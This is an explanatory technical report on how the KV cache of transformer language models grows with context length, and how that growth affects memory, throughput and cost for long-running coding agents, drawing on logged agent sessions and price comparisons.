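# Does growing inference memory limit long-context models as agents?

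## What does a language model keep in memory during a session, and why does it grow?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Nearly all current models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. To predict the next word, a transformer uses all the earlier text, and it keeps an internal record of that text in the memory of the chip that runs it. The record gets longer with every word the model reads or writes. This growth hardly matters in a short exchange with a chatbot, but it matters more for agents, which are programs that let a model work through a task by itself, running commands and reading files for minutes or hours. Engineers disagree about how far the growing record limits such agents.

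### Tokens, keys and values

The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. In Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, a token covers almost four characters of English on average, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The version with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called weights) is a convenient example because Meta published its dimensions, though it is far behind today's best models.

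Each token enters Llama-3-70B as a vector, a list of 8,192 numbers, and passes through 80 layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. Attention runs in several parallel "heads", each with its own learned weights, so different heads can pick up different relations between tokens.

Inside a head, the model multiplies the token's vector by learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query is a search term, the key is a label to match it against, and the value is the content behind the label. The head compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds up the values using those weights. In symbols, the output is softmax(qKᵀ/√d)V, where q is the query, K and V are the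 stacked keys and values, and d is the head dimension, the number of entries in each vector (128 in Llama-3-70B).

A layer uses a token's query only once, when it processes that token, but it uses the token's key and value again for every later token. The key and value never change, because tokens in these models can't attend to later ones. *What are KV caches really?* (Lockwood, 2026) gives these two properties as the reason to store keys and values, in what is called the KV cache.

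A naive program without a KV cache passes the whole text through the model again for each new token. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the textbook How To Scale Your Model, calculates that generating n tokens this way takes feed-forward work proportional to n² and attention work proportional to n³. A KV cache reduces these to n and n².

### Prefill and decode

A call to the model has two phases. In the first, prefill, the model processes the input. Layer by layer, it computes a query, key and value for each input token, writes the keys and values into the cache, and lets each token attend to the ones before it. The server has all the input from the start, so the chip can process many tokens in parallel. *MCF* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how servers often cut a long input into chunks, each of which must attend to all the earlier ones. Prefill ends with probabilities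 for the first new token.

Decode, the phase in which the model writes, is a loop:

1. The server picks a token according to the probabilities.
2. That token passes through the layers. In each one, the model computes its query, key and value and appends the key and value to the cache.
3. The layer compares the query with all the keys in the cache and mixes the values.
4. The last layer gives probabilities for the next token, and the loop starts again, until the model produces a marker that ends the output.

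Each generated token depends on the one before, so the chip cannot generate the tokens of a single text in parallel. In prefill, the chip uses each weight it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed limits the pace. In decode, the chip fetches the weights and the entire cache to produce one more token per text. Singh (2026) calculates in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* that Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its high-bandwidth memory (HBM, the fast memory attached to an AI chip). Decoding one text with 16-bit weights needs only about one operation per byte, so the arithmetic units are mostly idle while the chip reads from memory.

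### The size of the cache

For each token, the model stores one key and one value in every key-value head of every layer. The size of the cache is therefore:

**2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number**

The 2 counts the key and the value. Llama-3-70B has 64 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, because each group of eight query heads shares one key and one value. Meta chose this design, called grouped-query attention, partly to shrink the cache. At two bytes per 16-bit number, one token needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes. The same token takes about four bytes as plain text, so the cache for a document is about 80,000 times as large as the document itself.

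At 128,000 tokens, the length of a substantial book, the cache takes up about 42 GB. The model's weights take up another 140 GB, and an H100 has 80 GB of HBM, so the model needs more than one chip even without the cache. At a million tokens, the cache would take up 328 GB, more than the combined memory of four H100s. The million-token figure is hypothetical, because Meta trained the model on texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

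The cache grows linearly, so doubling the number of tokens doubles the memory it uses. Designers can reduce the other factors in the formula, and newer models have far smaller caches per token, but this only slows the growth. Keeping memory constant as tokens accumulate requires a different kind of memory, a fixed-size state that the model updates but never extends.

### Why an agent sends everything again

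*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob et al., 2026) divides the work of coding agents into sessions, requests and steps. A session is the whole conversation, including the files and command outputs accumulated in it. A request is one task from the user within it, such as fixing a failing test. A step is one call to the model and the tool calls the model makes in response. In the first step, the model might call a tool to run the test. The agent program runs the test and appends the output to the context, and in the next step the model might call a tool to read a source file. The steps continue until the model returns an answer instead of a tool call.

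A language model carries nothing over from one call to the next, and its weights stay the same during use, so each call depends on the text in its input. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs a program on the user's computer that sends, at each step, the instructions, the tool descriptions, all earlier messages, and every tool call with its result. OpenAI offers a way to refer to an earlier response without resending it, but Codex did not use it as of January 2026, mainly so that each call would stand alone and customers who forbid OpenAI to store their data could still use the agent. Resending the history affects network traffic more than memory, because the model needs the keys and values of the whole history either way.

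The repetition adds up quickly. If a session starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and each step adds 2,000, the fiftieth call has a manageable input of 108,000 tokens. But the inputs to all fifty calls total 2.95 million tokens, about 27 times the length of the history.

### Prefix caching

A server can avoid most of that work by keeping the KV cache when a step ends. Because the next input begins with exactly the same tokens, the server can reuse the stored keys and values and run prefill only on the new part. In the example above, prefill would cover at most 108,000 tokens over the whole session. This is called prefix caching, and coding agents depend on it. Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a guide to the company's agent Claude Code, says that without it the server would reprocess the full history each time.

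*The Storage View of KV Cache* (Chen, Waddington and colleagues, 2026) states that a server can reuse a stored block only when exactly the same tokens appear again after the same prefix. In an example from *How To Scale Your Model*, a server that has processed "I like dogs" can reuse the stored keys and values for "I like" when it processes "I like cats". It could not reuse those for "like dogs" after a different first word. From the second layer upwards, a token's key and value are computed from a vector that already contains information from earlier tokens, so a change near the beginning makes the stored keys and values for all later tokens unusable.

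This is a practical problem for agents because ordinary actions can break the match. Bolin lists several, including switching models and changing the available tools mid-conversation. An early version of Codex had a bug that listed some tools in a varying order, which caused cache misses. Where possible, Codex now reports a changed setting in a new message at the end of the history instead of editing the earlier text.

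Bolin also writes that cache hits make running the model "linear rather than quadratic". This is right for the number of tokens that go through prefill, but not for attention, since every new token still attends to the entire history, including the stored part. In Singh's example, 32,000 new tokens follow a stored prefix of 96,000. The new tokens are a quarter of the text, but processing them takes about 35% of the computation for the full 128,000. Cache hits don't reduce the work of decode, because the model must still read the accumulated cache at every step, as Zhu and colleagues point out.

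### Linear memory, quadratic computation

The cache grows by the same amount with each token, but the attention computation in prefill grows faster, because the thousandth token is compared with a thousand keys and the hundred-thousandth with a hundred thousand. A text of s tokens therefore requires about s²/2 comparisons per head. The rest of the work in prefill, mainly multiplication by the weights, is a fixed amount per token.

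How much the quadratic part matters depends on the model. For Llama-3-70B, Singh finds that attention accounts for 55% of prefill computation at 128,000 tokens, and that doubling the context from there multiplies the total by 3.1. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX and used to work on Google's AI chips, leaves the quadratic term out of his estimates in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, an interview from April 2026, and says it becomes noticeable in the millions of tokens. That cannot be right for Llama-3-70B, because all 80 of its layers use full attention (each new token reads the keys and values of all earlier ones). It is more plausible for models in which most layers only attend to a short stretch of recent text, a design Pope mentions in the same interview. In both kinds of model, prefix caching spares an agent most of this computation after the first step, as long as the server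 still has the cache.

### Capacity, bandwidth and quality

When people say that a model "can't handle" a long context, they may mean any of three things.

Memory capacity determines whether the cache fits. Nvidia's B200 chip has 192 GB of HBM, and Singh calculates that this leaves room for about 159,000 tokens of cache alongside the weights of Llama-3-70B. One long session can fill that space, or several short ones can share it.

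Bandwidth is how fast the chip can read the cache. The B200 reads about 8 terabytes per second, so a 42 GB cache adds roughly 5 milliseconds to each new token. More capacity does not necessarily make reads faster. A server has plenty of cheaper memory outside the AI chip, but reading the same cache once over the usual connection would take 0.66 seconds, which is far too slow for decode. Conversely, sparse attention reads only a selected part of the cache for each new token, but this frees no space if the server keeps the rest.

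How well a model uses what it has stored depends little on hardware. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* cites Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. Models sometimes acted erratically and lost large sums long before their context windows (the most tokens a model accepts in one call) were full. The example is dated, since those models were of the Gemini 2.5 Pro generation, and models' use of long inputs has improved quickly. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that the longest windows had grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023, and that the input length at which top models reached 80% accuracy on two long-context benchmarks had risen more than 250-fold in nine months.

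### Impractical, or only dearer?

Linear growth is fairly mild, since ten times the history needs ten times the memory. Companies can buy more memory, so the question is whether long sessions become too expensive to be practical or just more expensive.

Pope leans towards the view that memory makes much longer contexts impractical. In his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he argues that context lengths rose quickly to between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens, then stayed there for a year or two because that is where costs balance. He says going far beyond that would be "cost-prohibitive", and he sees no good way around the limited bandwidth of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). His range can only describe typical use, since Gemini 2.5 Pro already accepted a million tokens. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, mentions that Google charged 50% more for Gemini 3.1 above 200,000 tokens, so contexts of that scale look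 more expensive but not impractical. Epoch AI reports that Google DeepMind held back a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window because of its cost, but Epoch still expects better hardware and algorithms to overcome such obstacles.

The disagreement is greater for agents meant to run for weeks or years. Patel suggests that a model with a month of work experience in its context might need 100 million tokens. At Llama-3-70B's rate, that comes to 33 terabytes for one agent, or all the HBM of about 170 B200 chips. That would be impractical, but the figure assumes an old model with a large cache, an agent that never discards anything, and a server that keeps the whole cache in the most expensive memory available. It isn't clear that a working agent needs any of these.

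## How does a longer context slow the model and reduce the sessions a machine can serve?

With a longer context, the chip has more to read before it can produce each new token, and each session takes up more memory, leaving room for fewer sessions. On a busy machine, the user may hardly notice the extra reading, while the operator gets far less output from the same hardware.

### Operations per byte

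A program's arithmetic intensity is the number of arithmetic operations it performs for each byte it reads from memory. An H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so if a program's intensity is lower than that, the arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data.

That number is the chip's arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth. Nvidia's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that speed applies only to matrices with many zeros that the chip can skip. For other matrices, the speed is half that, and dividing it by the bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second gives 295.

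Decoding a single session takes only about 1 operation per byte of weights read. The ratio is a little higher for the cache in Llama-3-70B, where eight query heads share each stored key and value. Each head does a multiplication and an addition with every number, so the chip does 16 operations per two-byte number, or 8 per byte. Ma and Patterson (2026) conclude in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the main problems in running language models are memory and the connections between chips, rather than arithmetic.

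### What sessions can share

Servers improve the ratio by batching many sessions into one decode step, which produces one new token for each. The chip reads the weights once for the whole batch, so the intensity of this part of the work is roughly the number of sessions. With about 295 sessions, the work on the weights alone would be enough to keep an H100's arithmetic units busy. Schreiber, writing for the German company Aleph Alpha, describes the weights as a fixed part of the work in every decode step, which the server can spread over the batch, and the cache as a variable part added to it.

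Each session has its own history, so every session added to a batch adds another cache to read. Attention's operations and the bytes it reads grow in proportion, so its intensity stays at 8 operations per byte for any number of sessions. Singh calculates that with 128,000 tokens per session, no batch size can raise the intensity of the whole decode step above about 11.

*Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) took detailed measurements on GPUs and found that memory bandwidth still limited speed with large batches. The attention program spent more than half of its cycles waiting for data, even at those batch sizes. Some earlier work had assumed that a large enough batch would make arithmetic the limit instead.

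Sessions that begin with the same text are a partial exception, because the server can store the keys and values for that text once. Many users of an agent share the same instructions and tool descriptions at the start of their contexts. In Singh's example, eight sessions share their first 96,000 tokens and have 32,000 tokens each of their own. Storing the shared part once reduces the total cache size from 336 GB to 115 GB. In Singh's accounting, though, each session still reads the shared part separately at every step, so sharing saves memory without reducing the amount of data read.

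Mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the largest recent ones, also benefit less from batching. Their feed-forward weights are split into "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them. If there are 64 experts and each token uses two, a batch of 64 sessions sends an average of two tokens to each expert. The chip then uses those weights twice per read instead of 64 times. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026), in *The qs Inequality*, point out that a mixture-of-experts model reads as much cache per token as a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) with the same attention design. The mixture-of-experts model also has to keep every expert in memory, which leaves less room for caches. They estimate that at 128,000 tokens, a dense model as good as DeepSeek-V3 would produce 4.5 times as many tokens on the same hardware. That number depends heavily on an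 estimate of how large the dense model would have to be to match DeepSeek-V3.

### When cache reads exceed weight reads

In each decode step, the server reads the weights once and every cache in the batch once. For Llama-3-70B with 16-bit numbers:

**bytes read per step = 140 GB + 327,680 bytes × total tokens in all the caches**

The two parts are equal when the caches hold 140 GB ÷ 327,680 bytes, or about 427,000 tokens in total. That total can come from one session or from 32 sessions of about 13,000 tokens each. A batch of 295 sessions, which would keep an H100's arithmetic units busy on the weights, reaches it at only 1,400 tokens per session, or two or three pages of text. A batch that large can therefore leave the arithmetic units idle while the GPU reads the caches.

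Singh uses the crossover to distinguish three regimes:

- Below the crossover, the chip spends most of its reading time on weights, and a smaller cache makes decode only slightly faster.
- Above it, the caches take most of the time, and shrinking them brings a nearly proportional gain in speed.
- Once the caches no longer fit in memory, the server needs more chips or somewhere else to keep them.

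By Singh's calculation, compressing the cache to an eighth of its size makes decoding 1.25 times as fast for one session of 128,000 tokens, but 4.8 times as fast for a batch of 32 such sessions. The calculation ignores the work of decompression and any loss of quality. Singh thinks this difference explains most of the disagreement between published speedups. This is plausible, because a method can look nearly useless or very effective depending on the batch size its developers chose for the test.

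Singh calls the crossover "hardware-specific" in the abstract, but the formula contains no property of the hardware. Faster memory speeds up weight reads and cache reads by the same proportion. The hardware determines when memory runs out, which can happen before the crossover. A single B200 has room for only 159,000 cached tokens, so it fills up before reaching the crossover at 427,000. On that machine, weight reads always dominate and the middle regime doesn't exist. Singh also writes that cache reads "essentially always" limit long-context serving at scale, but for this model that is true only on machines with enough memory to hold many long sessions at once.

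### An example with eight H100s

A server with eight H100s, for example, has 640 GB of HBM and a combined bandwidth of 26.8 terabytes per second. Llama-3-70B divides evenly across the chips because each one can hold one of the eight key-value heads in every layer. The weights take up 140 GB, which leaves 500 GB for caches, enough for about 1.5 million tokens.

Suppose all sessions are equally long, the server runs as many as will fit, and all of them are generating text. Each step then takes at least as long as reading the weights and all the caches once.

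| Tokens per session | Sessions that fit | Data read per step | Tokens per second for each session | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 190 | 638 GB | 42 | 7,980 |
| 128,000 | 11 | 601 GB | 45 | 490 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 468 GB | 57 | 57 |

When a machine is full, each user gets about the same speed with 8,000 tokens of context as with 128,000. The machine has to read nearly all of its memory at every step, and reading 640 GB takes 24 milliseconds whether the memory holds many short caches or a few long ones. That limits each session to about 42 tokens per second. Sessions of 128,000 tokens are slightly faster only because eleven of them leave 39 GB unused, too little for a twelfth.

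Total output falls by a factor of 16, as much as the context grew. If the machine costs the same per hour, each generated token costs 16 times as much. At a million tokens of context, a single user occupies the whole server and gets 57 tokens per second, and each generated token costs about 140 times as much as it did at 8,000.

An operator can run fewer sessions than the machine has room for. With only eleven sessions of 8,000 tokens, each could run at about 159 tokens per second, compared with 45 for eleven sessions of 128,000 tokens, so the longer context makes each session 3.6 times slower. With just one session, the longer context reduces speed much less, from 188 tokens per second to 147, because the model's weights make up most of the data read at either length.

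Newer chips do not necessarily raise the limit of 42 tokens per second. The B200 has 2.4 times the memory and 2.4 times the bandwidth of an H100, so it also needs 24 milliseconds to read its full memory. AMD's MI300X has as much memory as the B200 but less bandwidth, so it needs 36 milliseconds. If memory and bandwidth increase by the same factor, a chip can serve more sessions, or longer ones, but each user still gets the same speed as before when the memory is full.

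The arithmetic units are idle most of the time in all of these cases. At full speed, they would finish a step with 190 short sessions in about 4 milliseconds and a step with eleven long sessions in 0.7 milliseconds.

These speeds are upper limits because the calculation assumes that the chips achieve their full bandwidth, that nothing else needs memory, and that the eight chips exchange intermediate results instantly. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* identifies communication delays between chips as a critical bottleneck for fast generation. The general method is still sound, since *LIMINAL*, a more detailed model of the same kind, predicted decode performance on existing hardware with an average error of 7.6%.

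The assumption that all sessions generate at once fits agents less well than chatbots. An agent often waits for a tool to finish, and meanwhile its cache takes up memory even though the chip isn't reading it.

### Calculations and measurements for other models

*VeriCache* (Yao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, Qwen-32B on a single H100. The weights take up 64 of the chip's 80 GB. With 2,000 tokens per session, each cache needs about 0.3 GB and the chip can serve around 50 sessions. With 100,000 tokens, a cache needs about 15 GB and only one session fits. These figures are also calculated, not measured, and the drop is this large partly because the weights leave only 16 GB for caches. A second H100 would add 80 GB for caches, enough for about five more long sessions.

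For a single session, the slowdown is much milder. Yao and colleagues estimate that on an H100, Llama-3.1-8B needs about 5 milliseconds per token with 5,000 tokens of context and 25 milliseconds with 500,000. The context is 100 times as long, but each token takes only five times as long because the chip has to read the model's 16 GB of weights in either case.

Qiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) report in *MosaicKV* that attention takes up 84.7% of the same 8-billion-parameter model's decode time at 128,000 tokens and 97.9% at a million. They used an Nvidia H800 with 80 GB of memory, which cannot hold the model's million-token cache of about 131 GB. For contexts that didn't fit, they timed some of the attention layers and extrapolated to the rest, so the 97.9% figure is an estimate.

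They give these shares without a batch size, though the shares depend heavily on it. The crossover for this model is about 122,000 tokens, so cache reads should make up roughly half of all reads for one session of 128,000 tokens. For four sessions, the batch size in their later speed tests, the formula gives 81% at 128,000 tokens and 97% at a million, close to what they report. The shares therefore look right for a small batch, but the lower one would be too high for a user with a machine to themselves.

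Qiang and colleagues also measured an A800, a related chip, while it decoded a request with 256,000 tokens of context. The attention program used 90.5% of the chip's memory bandwidth but only about 10% of the capacity of its general-purpose arithmetic cores.

A test in *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) shows more directly that batching stops helping. The test ran Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on one Nvidia H20 with 16,000 tokens per session. When a compression method held every cache to a fixed size, the smaller model's total output rose from 53 to 686 tokens per second as the batch grew from 1 to 32. With full caches, output changed comparatively little with batch size. The full caches also ran out of memory in 16 of the 48 combinations of model, length and batch size. The speeds are low for such small models, which suggests that software overhead was slowing them too. The contrast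 is therefore more informative than the exact numbers.

These are all full-attention models from 2024 and 2025. The same arithmetic applies to newer designs, but they use fewer bytes per token, so the crossover comes later and more sessions fit.

### Prefill gets in the way

The eight-H100 example covers only decode. A server for agents must also run prefill whenever a tool returns new text, often on the same chips. *AgentPerfBench* (Lau, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured the combined effect of prefill and decode by replaying recorded chats and agent sessions on H100s, with prefix caching on and up to 80 sessions at a time. In its coding sessions, a typical step had about 10,000 tokens of input and 32 of output, and a typical session had 85 steps.

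For Llama-3.1-8B on one H100, the median wait for the first token was 0.34 seconds in chat and 11.7 seconds in coding sessions. Each further token took 9 milliseconds in chat and 227 in coding sessions. An H100 can read its entire memory in 24 milliseconds, so about 200 of the 227 must have other causes. Much of that time is probably due to prefill for other sessions, which competes with decode for the same chip.

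Lack of memory probably makes this worse. Lau and colleagues calculate that one H100 can hold about 14 sessions of 32,000 tokens for this model, and that 80 typical coding sessions would need 155 GB, almost twice the chip's memory. A server that runs out of memory must make sessions wait, or discard caches and later repeat the prefill. The benchmark did not record how often either happened, so it can't separate the two effects. It also cut off sessions at 32,000 tokens, and longer ones would presumably do worse.

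The slowdown was much smaller for gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI with 24 layers rather than Llama's 32. Its median wait for the first token rose from 0.27 to 2.2 seconds, and the time per further token only doubled, to 17 milliseconds. It completed slightly more model calls per second in coding sessions than in chat, partly because the coding outputs were very short. The Llama results may therefore not be typical of agents in general.

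Lau and colleagues also raised the load from 200 simultaneous sessions to 320. Of 66 agent configurations, 41 stayed within 10% of their earlier throughput and 15 lost more than that. The agent workloads they highlight, which lost between 43% and 76%, were among the worst cases. Chat throughput rose by a median of 11%. For most agent workloads, the machine was already full at 200 sessions, so adding more brought little benefit but usually didn't reduce throughput sharply.

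They recommend running prefill and decode on separate chips, so that long inputs no longer interrupt sessions that are generating text. The server then has to send each cache from one group of chips to the other. For Llama-3-70B at 128,000 tokens, the cache is 42 GB, and Singh calculates that sending it would take 0.84 seconds over a 400-gigabit network link.

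## What do recorded agent sessions show about context length, speed and cost?

To find out how long contexts get in ordinary work, Zhu and colleagues collected the logs of their own coding agents. Claude Code and Codex both save a record of each session on the user's computer, with the time of every event and the number of tokens in every model call. The resulting dataset, TraceLab, covers 4,265 sessions by 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026, with about 357,000 steps and 433,000 tool calls. Most of the steps ran on versions of Claude Opus 4 or GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced.

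### Long inputs, short outputs

In the median step, the server reused about 119,000 tokens from its cache, processed 875 further input tokens and generated 214. If each token took as much memory as it does in Llama-3-70B, a context of that length would need 39 GB. That is close to the 128,000-token case in the example where eight H100s had room for only eleven sessions. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish how many bytes their models store per token, but the number is probably lower than Llama-3-70B's.

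The two agents had similar medians, but Claude Code's longest contexts were much longer. One Claude Code step in ten reread more than 467,000 cached tokens, and one in a hundred reread more than 918,000. For Codex, whose models had a shorter context window, one step in a hundred reread more than 231,000.

These figures describe steps, which come mostly from long sessions. Most sessions are much shorter. The median session had one user request and 15 further steps that followed tool results, so at the average rate of growth it would end below 50,000 tokens. But one session in a hundred had more than 1,100 such steps. The typical model call therefore comes from a session that strains memory, even though the typical session puts little strain on it.

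The context grew at almost every step, by an average of 1,719 tokens in Claude Code and 1,838 in Codex. This growth includes the model's output, tool results and anything the user typed. Codex shortened the context, usually by a small amount, at 31% of the steps that began with a user's message, compared with fewer than 2% for Claude Code.

Compaction, in which the agent replaces a long history with a summary, happened at least once in 9.7% of sessions. The share was 18.4% for Codex and 4.5% for Claude Code, as expected from their different context windows. Sessions with compaction averaged 3.7 compactions each, and 86.5% of all compactions came in the middle of a task rather than when the user sent a message. Zhu and colleagues counted only drops of at least 64,000 tokens near a session's peak, so they would have missed smaller summaries. Since compaction happens in long sessions, it must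 affect much more than 9.7% of the work.

### Where the money goes

Zhu and colleagues priced every step at the companies' list prices, for a total of about $40,400. Rereading cached tokens made up 59.5% of this, new input 29.2% and output 11.2%. The mean cost of a session was $9.70 and the median was $0.61, while the most expensive 1% of sessions each cost more than $178. Developers with a subscription would have paid different amounts.

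Rereading cached tokens cost the most because the agents did so much of it. For Claude Opus, a million output tokens cost $25, or 50 times as much as a million cached tokens at $0.50, but the agents reread about 280 cached tokens for each token they generated.

The 29.2% for "new input" covers everything the server had to run through prefill, and only 19% of those tokens were text the model had never seen. Most of the rest was old history that had dropped out of the cache, often because the user had been away too long. If the dollars divide roughly as the tokens do, old text accounted for more than 80% of the total cost.

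A smaller part was the model's own output. With Claude models and GPT-5.5, the output of one step mostly became uncached input to the next, so the customer paid for it once as output and again as input. GPT-5.4 mostly reused the stored keys and values. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on how the companies divide the work between machines. If one group of chips runs prefill and another runs decode, keeping the output's cache means sending it back to shared storage. It may be simpler to discard the cache and run prefill on the few hundred output tokens.

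Overall, the servers still supplied 95.7% of input tokens from the cache. The remaining 4.3% cost half as much as all the cached tokens together, because an uncached token cost at least ten times as much as a cached one at the time.

### How much slower?

TraceLab's main speed measure divides output tokens by the time between the last input and the last output, which includes the wait for the first token. By this measure, Claude models generated about 50 to 54 tokens per second over most of their context range and about 43 near 740,000 tokens. Codex slowed more clearly, from about 43 tokens per second with 12,000–23,000 tokens of context to 29 near 185,000.

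For Codex, Zhu and colleagues could also measure the wait for the first token separately from decode speed. As context grew from 12,000 to 185,000 tokens, the median wait rose from 1.5 to 2.9 seconds, and decode speed fell from 74 to 55 tokens per second. A typical Codex output of 184 tokens would therefore take about 4.0 seconds with the short context and 6.2 with the long one. More than half of the extra time is spent waiting for the first token, so faster cache reads during decode would remove less than half of the slowdown.

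With a context 15 times as long, a Codex step took roughly one and a half times as long. This slowdown is much smaller than the 16-fold fall in total output in the eight-H100 example, but it measures time per step rather than total output. A session's speed depends on the combined length of all the caches in its batch, so its own length may make little difference. The operator can also keep long sessions fast by spreading them over more machines. This small slowdown is therefore weak evidence that long contexts are cheap to serve.

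Speeds also varied widely at every length. Contexts of different lengths came from different models, users and times of day, and the logs do not record server load. The drop near 740,000 tokens might partly reflect which models people used for their longest sessions.

Slower generation also matters less when an agent spends much of its time running tools. The average request took 4.3 minutes, of which tools took about 60% and the model about 40%. If Claude's speed falls from 54 to 43 tokens per second, the average request gets about 10% longer. But a few very slow tools dominate that average. The median request took 38 seconds, nearly all of it model time, so the user would notice most of the slowdown.

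Over whole sessions, the model was generating 3.3% of the time. User pauses, including nights when sessions stayed open, made up 92.3%.

### Other recordings

The 43 developers whose sessions TraceLab records come from one research community, and Zhu and colleagues warn that other organisations may use agents differently. The logs come from the users' computers, so the explanations for what happened on the servers are inferences. A few very long sessions account for much of the total, so another group of the same size could easily produce a different average.

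An earlier dataset gives only limited support, because it comes from the same university. For *CacheWise*, Tiwari, Peter and colleagues (2026) recorded Claude Code sessions by members of their lab, about 10 million tokens in all. The median session lasted 36 minutes from the first model call to the last, compared with about 5 minutes in TraceLab. But in both datasets, tool results triggered far more model calls than users did, with a median ratio per session of 20 to 1 in *CacheWise* and about 15 to 1 in TraceLab. *CacheWise* also compares its sessions with ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Without a cache, the coding agent's ratio of input to output tokens would be about 21 times the chatbot's.

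*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a larger benchmark that SemiAnalysis, a research firm covering the chip industry, published in August 2026. It consists of multi-turn coding sessions with contexts of up to a million tokens, and the firm says it spent more than $3 million on them. The sessions include subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a task. More than 95% of input tokens come from the cache, close to TraceLab's 95.7%. The firm's previous benchmark used single calls, typically with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. That ratio is 8 to 1, compared with about 560 to 1 from TraceLab's medians, so good results on the old test were weak evidence of how well hardware would run agents. Quilici and colleagues say that long agent sessions now dominate traffic on commercial inference servers and that their profile is changing fast,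 so TraceLab's lengths may already be out of date.

All three datasets are about programming. *CacheWise* also compares the coding sessions with T1 and Toucan, two collections of tool-using conversations from other kinds of work. The coding sessions had far more turns than either, but both collections use synthetic tasks, so they are a poor guide to how long an agent would work for a real customer. Zhu and colleagues name computer use and office automation as the next areas to record. An agent that reads whole web pages might add far more than 1,800 tokens per step, and one that answers short customer questions might stop after a few steps.

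### Rereading grows with the square of the number of steps

The cost of rereading follows from three numbers that anyone can measure for their own agent. Suppose a session starts with c tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, which are already in the cache, and each step adds a tokens. The first step rereads c tokens, the second c + a, the third c + 2a, and the last of n steps c + (n − 1)a. Adding these up gives:

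**tokens reread = nc + an(n − 1)/2**

Because the second term contains n², doubling the number of steps in a long session almost quadruples the cost, so cost grows faster than memory.

TraceLab suggests a value of about 1,800 for a. With a starting context of 20,000 tokens and the price of $0.50 per million cached tokens that applied to Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 during the study, the totals are:

- **100 steps** reread 10.9 million tokens, which costs about $5.50. The context ends at 200,000 tokens.
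- **500 steps** reread 234.6 million tokens, which costs about $117. The context ends at 920,000 tokens.

The other costs grow only in proportion to the number of steps. With TraceLab's average output of about 520 tokens per step and the Opus prices of the time, new input and output together cost about $2.40 for 100 steps and $12 for 500. If the cache never fails, rereading therefore makes up about 70% of the bill at 100 steps and 90% at 500.

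Restarting from a summary avoids most of the rereading cost. If the agent goes back to 20,000 tokens each time it reaches 200,000, the 500 steps become five runs of 100, and rereading costs about $27 instead of $117. Each summary adds about $0.35 at the same prices, or $1.40 for the four restarts, because the model has to read the 200,000 tokens once more, write perhaps 5,000 tokens, and process its new starting text. The summary may also leave out something the agent needs later, which these figures don't account for.

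With regular restarts, the average context stays near 110,000 tokens however long the agent runs, so the cost grows linearly with running time. An agent that works for a month costs about 30 times as much as one that works for a day. If a summary can replace the history, this is a strong reason to doubt that rereading costs alone rule out persistent agents.

Taking fewer steps also reduces the cost of rereading. Agents in TraceLab made an average of 1.2 tool calls per step, and Zhu and colleagues recommend combining more calls into each step. If an agent covered the same 900,000 tokens of new material in 250 steps of 3,600 tokens, rereading would cost about $59, half as much as before. The context would still end at the same length and occupy the same amount of memory. Calls can be combined only when the agent can choose the next one without seeing the result of the last.

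### Current prices

Cached tokens have become cheaper since the study, even for the most capable models. The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens and the cost of rereading in the 500-step example, assuming each model accepts an input of 920,000 tokens.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | 500 steps without restarts | 500 steps, restarting at 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
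| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $47 | $11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | $180 | $22 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $47 | $11 |

The Claude prices come from Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, which lists no surcharge for long contexts. Anthropic's rate card for a related model, Claude Mythos 5.1, lists a single price for all context lengths. Google Cloud also lists one rate for Gemini 4. The input price of its older Gemini 3.1 Pro doubles above 200,000 tokens, whether or not the input is cached. The 50% increase that Patel mentioned to Pope applies to output.

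OpenAI does charge extra for long requests. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory, a request with more than 272,000 input tokens costs twice as much for all its input, cached or not, including the first 272,000 tokens, and one and a half times as much for all its output. In the example, the agent crosses this threshold after 140 steps and all the remaining rereading costs double, which brings the total to $180. ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) gives the same basic prices. OpenAI's own table for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, has the same structure, with cached tokens at $1 per million in short contexts and $2 in long ones.

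The dollar totals show how much the pricing rules matter. Restarting at 200,000 tokens cuts the rereading bill by a factor of about four with Claude or Gemini and eight with GPT-6.2 Astra. The totals don't show which model is cheapest for a given job, because the models split text into tokens differently and may need different numbers of steps.

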